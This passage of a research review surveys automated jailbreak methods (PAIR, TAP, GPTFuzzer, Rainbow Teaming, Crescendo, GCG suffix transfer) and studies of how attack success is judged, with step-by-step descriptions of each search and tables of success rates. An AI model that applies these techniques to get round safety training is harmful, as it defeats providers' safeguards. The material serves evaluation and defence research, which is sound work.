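*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that interpreting these results requires the N attempts to differ from one another. The difference can come from random changes to the prompt, or from randomness in the target model or its defences. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by N. The median for its main experiments was between 0.97 and 1.00, so almost every attempt produced a new reply.

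### A model that rewrites the prompt

PAIR uses an attacker model to read each reply and revise the prompt. Suppose a provider's policy forbids the target model from naming the colour of a ripe banana. One search might go as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt asking for a short story about a child who buys a banana.
2. The target model writes the story but leaves out the colour.
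3. The judge compares the reply with the goal and returns 0.
4. The attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score. It notes that the target accepted the story but avoided describing the fruit, and writes a new prompt asking which paints an artist needs for a still life with a ripe banana.
5. The target model lists yellow paint for the banana. The judge returns 1, and the search stops.

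This search used two calls each to the attacker model, the target and the judge. The attacker model kept the history, while the target received each prompt as a new conversation. The first attack failed, but the reply was useful because it showed that the target would discuss the banana. An outright refusal would have suggested a different revision.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 such searches for each request, with up to three attempts per search, so they called the target at most 90 times per request. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model, and the 100 requests came from JailbreakBench, another public test set.

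| Target | Success rate | Average target calls per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | None succeeded |

The "twenty queries" in the paper's title is therefore more accurate for some targets than others, and the averages exclude requests on which the attack failed. The attack was still fast and cheap, averaging 34 seconds and about $0.03 against Vicuna.

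Chao and colleagues judged the replies with Llama Guard, an open classifier they chose partly because it rarely labeled a harmless reply a success. When they checked it against human experts, it missed 47% of real successes, so these success rates may be too low.

#### How much the feedback helps

The experiment used PAIR mostly as a broad search, although the method's description suggests patient refinement. Chao and colleagues found that a search was most likely to succeed on its first or second attempt. Further attempts brought diminishing returns, and performance fell in searches of more than 50 attempts because the attacker model began to repeat itself, so the researchers preferred many short searches to a few long ones. A first attempt cannot use feedback from the target, so many successes may come more from the attacker model's initial writing than from its use of replies.

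They also removed parts of the attacker model's instructions and attacked Vicuna again. The success rate fell from 93% to 76% without examples of attack prompts, and to 87% without the instruction to assess earlier attempts. The drop to 87% could be due to chance, since an apparently identical standard configuration scored 88% in the main experiment.

The choice of attacker model mattered more. With Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, compared with 78% for Vicuna itself and 69% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three, but the researchers suspect that its own safety training and trouble producing the required format lowered its success rate. A PAIR success rate therefore depends on both models, and a better attacker could raise it with no change to the target.

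### Branching and pruning

TAP extends PAIR by trying several revisions at once. In the banana example, the attacker model would write four revisions of the first prompt. If one went off topic and asked for a banana bread recipe, a second model, the evaluator, would discard it without querying the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies to the remaining prompts from 1 to 10. If none scores 10, the attack keeps up to ten of the best prompts and revises each in the same way. It stops after a success or after ten rounds.

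Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, compared it with PAIR on 50 requests and nine target models. Vicuna wrote the prompts for both attacks, and GPT-4 was the judge. Four of the results were:

| Target | TAP: success rate | TAP: average target calls | PAIR: success rate | PAIR: average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
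| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

On the two GPT models, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR and used fewer calls. TAP also did better on Claude 3 Opus, but some of that advantage may come from extra attempts. It averaged almost 120 calls per request there, while PAIR's limit was evidently 60, since it used exactly that many per request on Llama 2, where it never succeeded.

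GPT-4 both guided the search and judged whether it had succeeded, so the search could find replies that GPT-4 overrated as well as harmful ones. Mehrotra and colleagues addressed this by labelling the replies by hand, without seeing which method had produced them, and reported qualitatively similar results. They also repeated the comparison on 123 new requests, which they generated after finishing most of the experiments on the first 50, and again reported similar results.

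The researchers tested the effects of branching and pruning by removing each in turn and attacking GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 calls. Without branching, it succeeded on 48% with 33.1 calls, even though the researchers repeated the search up to 40 times to compensate for its narrowness. Without the step that removes off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% with 55.4 calls. The researchers explain that this version did worse despite sending more prompts because off-topic prompts can crowd useful ones out of the ten places available for the next round.

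TAP's original reported success rate on GPT-4o was 94%. In later tests, Luo and Han report 36% with up to 80 queries, and He and colleagues report 85% with up to 100 target calls. All three tests used different requests and judges, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that OpenAI had made the model safer.

Luo and Han also repeated the plain request up to 80 times as a control. On Claude Sonnet 4, TAP succeeded on 17% of requests, compared with 9% for plain repetition. Plain repetition did better on Vicuna, succeeding on 98% of requests compared with TAP's 75%. The original comparisons of PAIR and TAP had no such control, so a high success rate on a weak model could partly reflect how often that model answers the plain request anyway.

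### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods keep a pool of prompts. In each round, the attack makes variants of some of them, sends the variants to the target model and scores the replies. It keeps the prompts whose replies score well in the pool and makes the next variants from them.

GPTFuzzer mutates jailbreak prompts that people have written. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that it therefore needs prompts that already work, whereas TAP can start from the base request. Rainbow Teaming treats the task as a "quality-diversity" search, which looks for good prompts of many kinds instead of a single best prompt. This reduces the risk that the whole pool will resemble one early success.

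Selection depends on differences between scores. If the target refuses every variant in the same way, the scores are equal and the attack has no basis for choosing parents, so it amounts to random sampling with extra computation.

He et al. tested GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming on 200 requests with up to 100 target calls each, using Llama Guard 4 as the judge. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 78.5% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 15% against GPT-4o. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 96% and 63%, respectively. Rainbow Teaming also succeeded on 72.5% of requests against one of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models but on none against the other. Uniform refusals might explain this weak result, as with AutoDAN-Turbo.

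Luo and Han found that GPTFuzzer, given up to 80 queries, succeeded on 34% of requests against GPT-4o, about three times the rate for plain repetition. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded on 1%, compared with 9% for plain repetition. GPTFuzzer starts from old jailbreak prompts, which may be a disadvantage against a model trained to recognise them.

### Conversation as a search

Crescendo spreads the base request over a conversation, so no single message has to state it. The attacker begins with a general question about the topic, and each later message refers to something the target model has already written. To get the colour of a banana, an attacker might first ask about the history of still-life painting and then ask for more detail about a picture mentioned in the reply.

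If the target refuses, the attacker removes the refused message from the conversation and tries a different one. This might help because, under the theory of Wolf and colleagues, a refusal left in the conversation would make further good behaviour more likely. The attacker needs a service that lets users edit earlier messages, or must start a new conversation.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, examined the effect of earlier turns on Llama 2 70B. The goal was to make the model write a paragraph containing a swear word, and the conversation took three turns. They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the reply would open with a word of agreement:

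| Conversation | Estimated chance of compliance at the last turn |
|---|---|
| All three turns | 99.9% |
| First turn left out | 17.3% |
| All three turns, but the last message identifies the word instead of referring back to it | Less than 1% |

The last row is the most informative because only the final wording of the conversation changed. The model was far more likely to continue with its own material than to act on an explicit request. But this was a single example on one open model, and a reply that starts by agreeing doesn't always give a complete answer.

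#### The automated experiment

Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack with GPT-4 as the attacker model. It used the latest reply and a summary of the earlier ones to generate the next message. They ran the attack ten times on each of 50 requests, with up to ten rounds per run, which allowed roughly 100 target calls per request. GPT-4 also judged the replies. A second GPT-4 judge checked the reasoning of the first, which sometimes stated that a reply completed the task but did not label it a success. The researchers reviewed the highest-scoring replies by hand.

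The table shows two ways of counting the results for Crescendo and PAIR. PAIR was run ten times with GPT-4 as its attacker model.

| Attack and target | Average success per run | Requests with at least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo on GPT-4 | 56.2% | 98% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 40.0% | 76% |
| Crescendo on Gemini Pro | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR on Gemini Pro | 33.0% | 80% |

Crescendo led under either measure, but the choice changes the size of its lead and the apparent safety of the target.

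The comparison with other methods also involved judgement calls. One of these methods, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. It had no public code, so Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, took examples from another dataset, and reduced their number to 100. These changes were reasonable, but the method's original designers might have got a better result.

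The researchers also carried out the attack by hand on several public chat services and succeeded on almost every task. In a few cases on Gemini, a filter removed the reply, and they counted a success after confirming that the attack worked through an interface without the filter. Those cases show a weakness in the chat model, but not in the full service with its filter.

#### Later evidence on conversations

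*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo against a model with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. The researchers ran 20 attacks for each goal, allowing ten turns and ten withdrawn messages per attack. An automated judge scored 54.2% of the attacks as successful, whereas earlier work had found that single-turn attacks succeeded against such a model only 3.8% of the time on average. The judge's scores did not always match the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand, which confirmed that the defence can fail in conversation. The exact success rate is less certain.

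Best-of-N also got past circuit breakers in a single turn, succeeding on 52% of requests with 10,000 copies. A low success rate for single attempts is therefore weak evidence of how a model will hold up against an attacker who can keep trying, either by continuing a conversation or by starting again.

### Transfer from a surrogate model

An attacker can avoid almost all contact with the target by searching on a surrogate. The suffix attack GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, works as follows:

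1. The attacker chooses an opening that agrees to the request and measures how likely the surrogate is to begin its reply that way.
2. The surrogate's gradients indicate which replacement tokens in the suffix might make this opening more likely.
3. The attacker tests a batch of these replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats the process.
4. Once the suffix works for one request, the attacker adds a second request and looks for a suffix that works for both, and so on.

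The attacker can also add up the measurements from several surrogates so that the suffix depends less on the peculiarities of any one model. The attacker sends only the finished suffix to the target.

When Chao and colleagues ran GCG for comparison, its search needed about 256,000 evaluations per request and nearly two hours on a high-end graphics processor. But these evaluations run on the attacker's own computer, where a provider cannot count or limit them.

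GCG elicited harmful behaviour from Vicuna on 99 of 100 requests. Zou and colleagues also tested suffixes from open models on commercial ones and reported success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against PaLM 2 and 2.1% against Claude. They suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output. If so, how well a suffix transfers depends on how closely the open model resembles the target, and a high success rate against one company's models does not predict the rate against another's.

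Transfer from Vicuna soon looked much weaker. Chao and colleagues measured a success rate of 57% against GPT-3.5, but only 4% against GPT-4 and 0% against Claude. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 4 of 50 suffixes worked on a different version of GPT-3.5, and none worked on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. They suggest this may be because providers updated their models against GCG, or because suffixes that look like gibberish transfer less readily than ordinary language.

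Their results for TAP are consistent with the second reason. Of 42 prompts TAP found for GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o. But only 6 worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2, so readable prompts do not transfer to every model either. These experiments also show that an attacker does not need to own the first model, because a prompt PAIR or TAP found by querying one commercial service can be tried on another.

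By 2026, adding a transferred GCG suffix to a request worked little better than sending the request alone. In Luo and Han's test, which allowed up to 15 queries per request, the suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 7% for the plain requests. Against Claude Sonnet 4, they succeeded on 2%, compared with 5% for the plain requests. The strongest transferred attack in the same test succeeded on 44% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9% against GPT-4o. A provider that has stopped GCG still has to test the other transferred attacks separately.

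## Measurement studies: what counts as a successful attack

The choice of judge can change the result of an attack experiment more than the choice of attack. In an October 2026 experiment, one method succeeded on 96% of requests according to one judge and 2.7% according to another. Several groups have therefore studied how success is measured instead of proposing another attack.

### Four kinds of judge

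The simplest judge is a program that searches each reply for phrases typical of refusals, such as an apology, and records a success if it finds none. It therefore counts off-topic text and gibberish as successes, and it can count a reply that apologises and then answers the request as a refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite an attack that scored 0% on every model under phrase matching but up to 43% under another judge.

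A trained classifier learns from replies labelled by people. It is quick and applies the same standard each time, but it may do badly on replies unlike those it learned from, and jailbreak prompts often produce unusual replies.

The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the base request, the reply and a set of written criteria. This kind of judge is more flexible, but its verdict may depend on how an answer is presented. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, had three small models rate answers from 1 to 10 for general quality. Making the answers longer without adding information raised two models' average ratings by about 0.2 points and lowered the third's by 0.28. Rating general quality is a different task from judging jailbreaks, so this is only evidence of a possible problem.

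Researchers usually check automated judges against human judgments, but human judges are slow and need the right expertise. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that deciding whether dangerous instructions would work takes specialist knowledge, which a language model acting as judge may also lack.

### The StrongREJECT score

The best-known rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which found that earlier judges significantly overstated success compared with human judgements. The judge answers three questions about each reply. Did the model refuse (r = 1) or not (r = 0)? How specific was the reply, from 1 to 5 (s)? How convincing was it, also from 1 to 5 (c)? The score is

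(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8.

The sum of the specificity rating s and the convincingness rating c runs from 2 to 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 gives a score from 0 to 1. For example, if the target model gives a lemonade recipe with every ingredient but slightly doubtful quantities, and the judge rates it 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, the score is (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0 regardless of the other ratings. Under the rubric, a reply with no relevant content counts as a refusal, so a story about a lemonade stand also scores 0.

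An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no verdict must choose a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes. The recipe above passes, but a reply with the middle rating of 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

A judge without knowledge of how to make lemonade might give a high score to a confident recipe that used salt instead of sugar. The score is therefore a better test of whether the model tried to answer than of whether the answer works.

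### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardised

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench in 2024 so that researchers could test attacks on the same requests with the same judge. The judge, a classifier fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, decides whether a reply is harmful, not just whether the model failed to refuse. HarmBench also fixes the number of tokens each target model generates, because its designers found that measured success rates fell as replies grew longer.

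JailbreakBench, released the same year by a team that included PAIR's designers, standardised more of the experiment. The team also asked researchers to say whether an attack was black-box, white-box or transferred from another model.

Fixing the length of replies makes results easier to reproduce, but Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that it removes the underlying problem. Adding words to the end of a harmful reply would rarely make it harmless, so if longer replies score lower, the judge's errors probably vary with length. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same protocol and both get wrong results.

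### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on the open-weight models Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. They judged the replies with phrase matching, a trained classifier from 2023, and Qwen3-30B using the StrongREJECT rubric.

The low-resource-language attack translates the request into four languages that are rare in training data and translates the replies back into English. The persuasion attack has another model rephrase the request using persuasion techniques. The rewriting attack has the target model itself rephrase the request over several rounds. The in-context attack precedes the request with examples of a model complying. The table gives average success rates over the three models.

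| Method | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (the version that evolves prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
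| Unchanged request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource-language attack ranked first under two judges and last under the third. To find out why, the researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. For example, if it were asked in Zulu how to make lemonade, it might reply "How is lemonade made?", which contains no refusal and no recipe. Vicuna most likely treated the prompt as a translation task.

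The judges cannot be ranked from lenient to strict, because their order changes with the attack. The trained classifier scored the low-resource-language attack far higher than the rubric did, but it recorded no successes for DeepInception, where the rubric recorded 56 out of 150. The classifier may have missed disallowed content inside DeepInception's fiction, or the rubric may have scored a detailed story too highly. The study lacks the trustworthy labels for individual replies that would be needed to decide between these explanations.

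Phrase matching did not always give the highest success rate. The persuasion attack on Vicuna scored 92% under phrase matching and 100% under the rubric, presumably because some replies contained a listed refusal phrase, perhaps as a disclaimer, but answered the request anyway.

Each column also reflects a way of choosing among replies to the same request. Phrase matching counted a success if any reply passed, the rubric judge took the highest score, and the classifier judged one reply that a separate model had picked. Some of the differences between columns may therefore come from how replies were chosen rather than from the judge.

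Nguyen and colleagues tested three small models on 50 requests, did not repeat the full experiment, and do not claim that any difference is statistically significant. Nobody had checked how accurately Qwen3-30B scores responses with this rubric. It also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was partly judging attacks it had helped produce. These limitations cast little doubt on the main finding, since a gap of 93 percentage points is unlikely to be noise, but they make the ranking in the last column much less certain.

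### What a success rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask when two success rates can be compared. They begin with the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard treatment. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is using them to estimate survival rates for other patients.

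Attack success rates work the same way. Researchers rarely care about the particular 50 or 100 requests in a test set. They want to know how likely the attack is to succeed on requests of that kind, and the measured rate is an estimate of that probability. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that researchers define the probability by writing down a probabilistic threat model with these parts:

- a criterion that would correctly decide, for any request and reply, whether the attack had succeeded;
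- a distribution over base requests, which says what kinds of request matter and how often each comes up;
- the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows, may do and can spend.

Nobody can apply the ideal criterion or the distribution of requests directly, so experiments use a judge in place of the criterion and a list of requests in place of the distribution. The conclusions are supposed to concern the ideal criterion, but experimenters have only the judge's verdicts.

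A comparison of two attack success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, meaning that the experiment measures those probabilities accurately. A narrow confidence interval is not evidence that either condition holds, because it reflects only how much the result might vary by chance.

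### Comparisons with unequal attempts

Published comparisons have failed the first condition. Generation Exploitation, an attack from 2023, leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. Its paper reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Generation Exploitation had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. A request that draws a disallowed answer only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 independent tries. They suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search.

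They also repeated the sampling experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 requests and 49 replies from each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all settings, although the original paper had claimed that some made the models more vulnerable. However, the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it moved others from practically no chance to a small one, which an attacker can exploit by trying repeatedly. The average success rate for single replies hid this change.

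Most comparisons underestimate how well an unaltered request can do when it is sent repeatedly. JailbreakRadar, a comparison of 17 attacks by Junjie Chu and colleagues, gave each attack roughly 50 tries per request but tried the unaltered request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and recorded a success rate of 83%. In the original comparison, the best attack reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the results don't prove that repetition beats those attacks, but they do mean that the original comparison cannot show how much the attacks added beyond repetition.

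Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each was allowed. Under their main rules, DeepInception had one reply per request and scored 32% with the rubric, while rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When they gave DeepInception five replies and rewriting a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change reduced both the number of rewriting's replies and the number of its starting points, and the researchers cannot say which mattered more. The two attacks still use different amounts of computation under the new rules, because rewriting makes extra calls to revise its prompts.

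In a further experiment, the researchers sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B unchanged and collected 100 replies to each at their software's default temperature. With one reply per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 replies, it was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers also read replies by hand and estimated a success rate of about 42%, without a formal definition of success.

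If a figure of about 42% is right, Llama 2 7B's training made disallowed answers rare for many requests without ruling them out. Nguyen and colleagues favour that reading but call it a hypothesis, because more sampling also produces more nonsense that a judge could mistake for disallowed answers. The model dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how often a current model would produce disallowed answers, but the testing method applies to any model that samples its replies.

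### Requests that break no rule

A success rate can also be too high because the requests are harmless. In JailbreakRadar, the plain requests succeeded on the first try between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and as much as 94% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps, which violates no provider's policy on any reasonable reading.

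They compared each of the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something forbidden rather than asking it to do so. For example, if a provider forbids lemonade recipes, a model can truthfully answer "Can you write a lemonade recipe?" with "Yes, I can" and not provide one. JailbreakRadar had reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Because answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one of the ten requests, that figure is weak evidence about whether the ban works.

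The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. A model may appear more vulnerable on one topic than another because the test's requests on that topic are easier. Chouldechova and colleagues see one clear exception, when both sets of requests reflect what users of a deployed service ask. The difference would then show how much more often the model misbehaves on one topic than the other in practice.

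### How a judge's errors distort the result

Suppose the requests are sound and every attack has the same number of attempts. The judge still makes errors, and they can change a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. With one reply per request, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

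Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two equally safe models, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it recognises 76% of the successful attacks against the first model and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is 46%. If it recognises 90% of the successes against the second model and miscounts 30% of the failures, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe, but only because the judge makes different errors on its replies.

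Such differences occur in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 often refused in a distinctive way that was rare in other models, and that both of their judges often misclassified these safe replies as compliance. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on a Claude Haiku model and 40% on a Claude Sonnet model, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Which model appeared safer therefore depended on the judge. Errors can also vary between attacks. Gibberish suffixes may make a target model ramble, and some judges tend to count rambling replies as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and attack, but few papers do.

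#### Picking the best of many replies

A judge's errors accumulate when an attack has many attempts and needs only one to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed replies. If an attack fails on a request 50 times and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one reply passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, so an attack that never worked would have a reported success rate of about 64%. Nguyen and colleagues make the same calculation for an error rate of 1% and get 39.5%.

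To keep this inflation below 5% over 50 replies, the judge can wrongly pass at most about one failed reply in 1,000. Few validation studies are large enough to confirm an error rate this low, because at that rate about three in four samples of 300 failed replies would contain no judging errors.

The judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If a target model gives nearly the same reply every time, a judge that classifies the first one correctly will probably classify the other 49 correctly too. If the replies are identical and the judge is consistent, the inflation stays at 2%. Real experiments should fall between 2% and 64%, probably nearer to 64% when the replies vary, as they do under repeated sampling at a high temperature.

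As the number of attempts grows, it usually matters less if the judge misses a success, because an attack that works several times gives the judge several chances to detect it. An evaluator who plans to collect many replies should therefore worry more about failures that the judge counts as successes. Checking every flagged reply by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did, is practical when few replies are flagged and the reader is competent to assess them.

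Attacks such as TAP use a judge's scores to guide the search. Using a different judge for the final verdict reduces the risk of counting a reply as a success only because the first judge overrated it, as long as the two judges don't share the same weaknesses.

### Whether the answer is any good

The success rate could exaggerate what the attacker gained even if the judge were right about every reply. Jailbreak prompts are often long and strange, and a model that has to decode a cipher or stay in character may give a worse answer than it would to a plain request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reported that attacks that got past safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

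Nikolić and colleagues devised a way to measure this loss without assessing dangerous answers. They took questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. For some tests they used a system prompt that forbade the topic, and for others they fine-tuned the model to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they reworded arithmetic problems to mention dangerous subjects, so that its own safety training caused the refusals. They then ran eight attacks and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

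(accuracy without refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusal training.

The second accuracy counts only requests that the model answered, so the tax doesn't depend on how often the attack succeeds.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only a little. Simply overriding the system prompt did not reduce it at all, so the refusal training itself had not damaged the model. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the reworded problems, and attacks on that model reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

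Attacks with similar success rates reduced the accuracy of the model's answers by very different amounts. Ranking attacks by success rate alone can therefore mislead an attacker, or a developer deciding which attack to defend against first. If one attack gets answers to 90% of requests and half of them are correct, it yields 45 correct answers per 100 requests. An attack that gets answers to 60% but doesn't reduce accuracy yields more.

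Part of PAIR's jailbreak tax may arise because the attacker model changes the question while disguising it, so the target solves a different problem. That can't be the whole explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's attacker model to leave the core of the question alone, and accuracy on the hardest competition problems still fell by over 40%.

#### Evidence from newer models

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy after a jailbreak, was no smaller in larger Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Claude models in a May 2026 study from Anthropic, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 attacks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking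 for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points, when allowed the maximum amount of reasoning before answering. Much of the difference came from attacks that encode the question in a cipher. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, which left Haiku 4.5 little chance of answering those questions.

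Some of the loss persisted on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, attacks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mostly tested recall. Attacks that added more text to the prompt also reduced accuracy more. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, the loss averaged 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. The researchers call the link with reasoning suggestive because they used only five sets of questions, which differ in other ways too.

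The two studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of attack. All 28 attacks in the 2026 study were fixed transformations that needed no other model to write them. It did not include PAIR or TAP, which caused some of the heaviest accuracy losses in the 2025 study, so its result doesn't show that a capable model would keep its accuracy under PAIR. The Claude models may also differ more in the relevant abilities, such as decoding, than the three sizes of Llama do.

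Both studies use harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and Zhu and colleagues say they assume the loss of accuracy carries over. Their questions were all multiple-choice, so a model that had lost every relevant ability would still guess some answers correctly, and the percentages probably understate the worst losses. They measured accuracy separately from whether an attack gets past a provider's safeguards, and most of their attacks did not get past current safeguards. They recommend that a developer arguing that a model is safe not assume jailbreaking will spoil its answers, unless tests of that model, attack and task show it.

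### JailMeter, a proposed remedy

If odd replies confuse judges, one remedy is to clean up the reply first. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, built a judge that works in stages, each carried out by a language model with its own instructions:

1. It divides the reply into pieces, each with a single meaning, such as a disclaimer or one step of a recipe.
2. It selects the pieces that bear on the base request.
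3. It scores the selection for relevance to the request and for conciseness, and revises it until the combined score stops improving or a limit on rounds is reached.
4. It decides whether the remaining text gives a complete answer.

If DeepInception got a model to write a lemonade recipe inside five layers of fiction, the judge would ignore the story and assess only the recipe. Without a recipe, the response would contain little that could count as a successful attack.

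Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, collected with 11 attacks and labelled by hand. They left out obvious refusals because most judges handle those correctly. JailMeter agreed with the labels 97.27% of the time. With only its final stage, which already used a careful rubric, agreement was 87.88%, so selecting the relevant text first seems to help. The table compares JailMeter with other judges on the same replies.

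| Judge | Accuracy | Share of real successes found | Share of passed replies that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 80.9% | 25.7% | 69.2% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 80.3% | 84.9% | 53.5% |
| A method based on Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 29.1% | 98.6% | 23.6% |

The accuracy column can mislead because only 73 of the 330 replies were successes, so a judge that answered "failed" every time would score 77.9%. The method based on Llama Guard got that score and found none of the successes. JailMeter does have a real advantage on these replies, but the other two columns show it better.

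These figures imply that JailMeter wrongly counted five of the 257 failed replies as successes, or about 2%, the rate used in the example of 50 replies. Its error rate over all failed replies should be lower, since the test left out the easy refusals. Even so, a judge this accurate on single replies could inflate the measured success rate of an attack that makes many attempts.

The researchers also wrote the definition of success, collected the replies, all from one target model, and assigned the labels. A judge built to a different definition would score lower for disagreeing with theirs. In a second test, JailMeter accepted all 100 of GPT-4's proper answers to ordinary requests, but the test included no failures, so a judge that accepted every reply would have scored the same. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might write prompts whose replies mislead the judge, but they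 did not test this.

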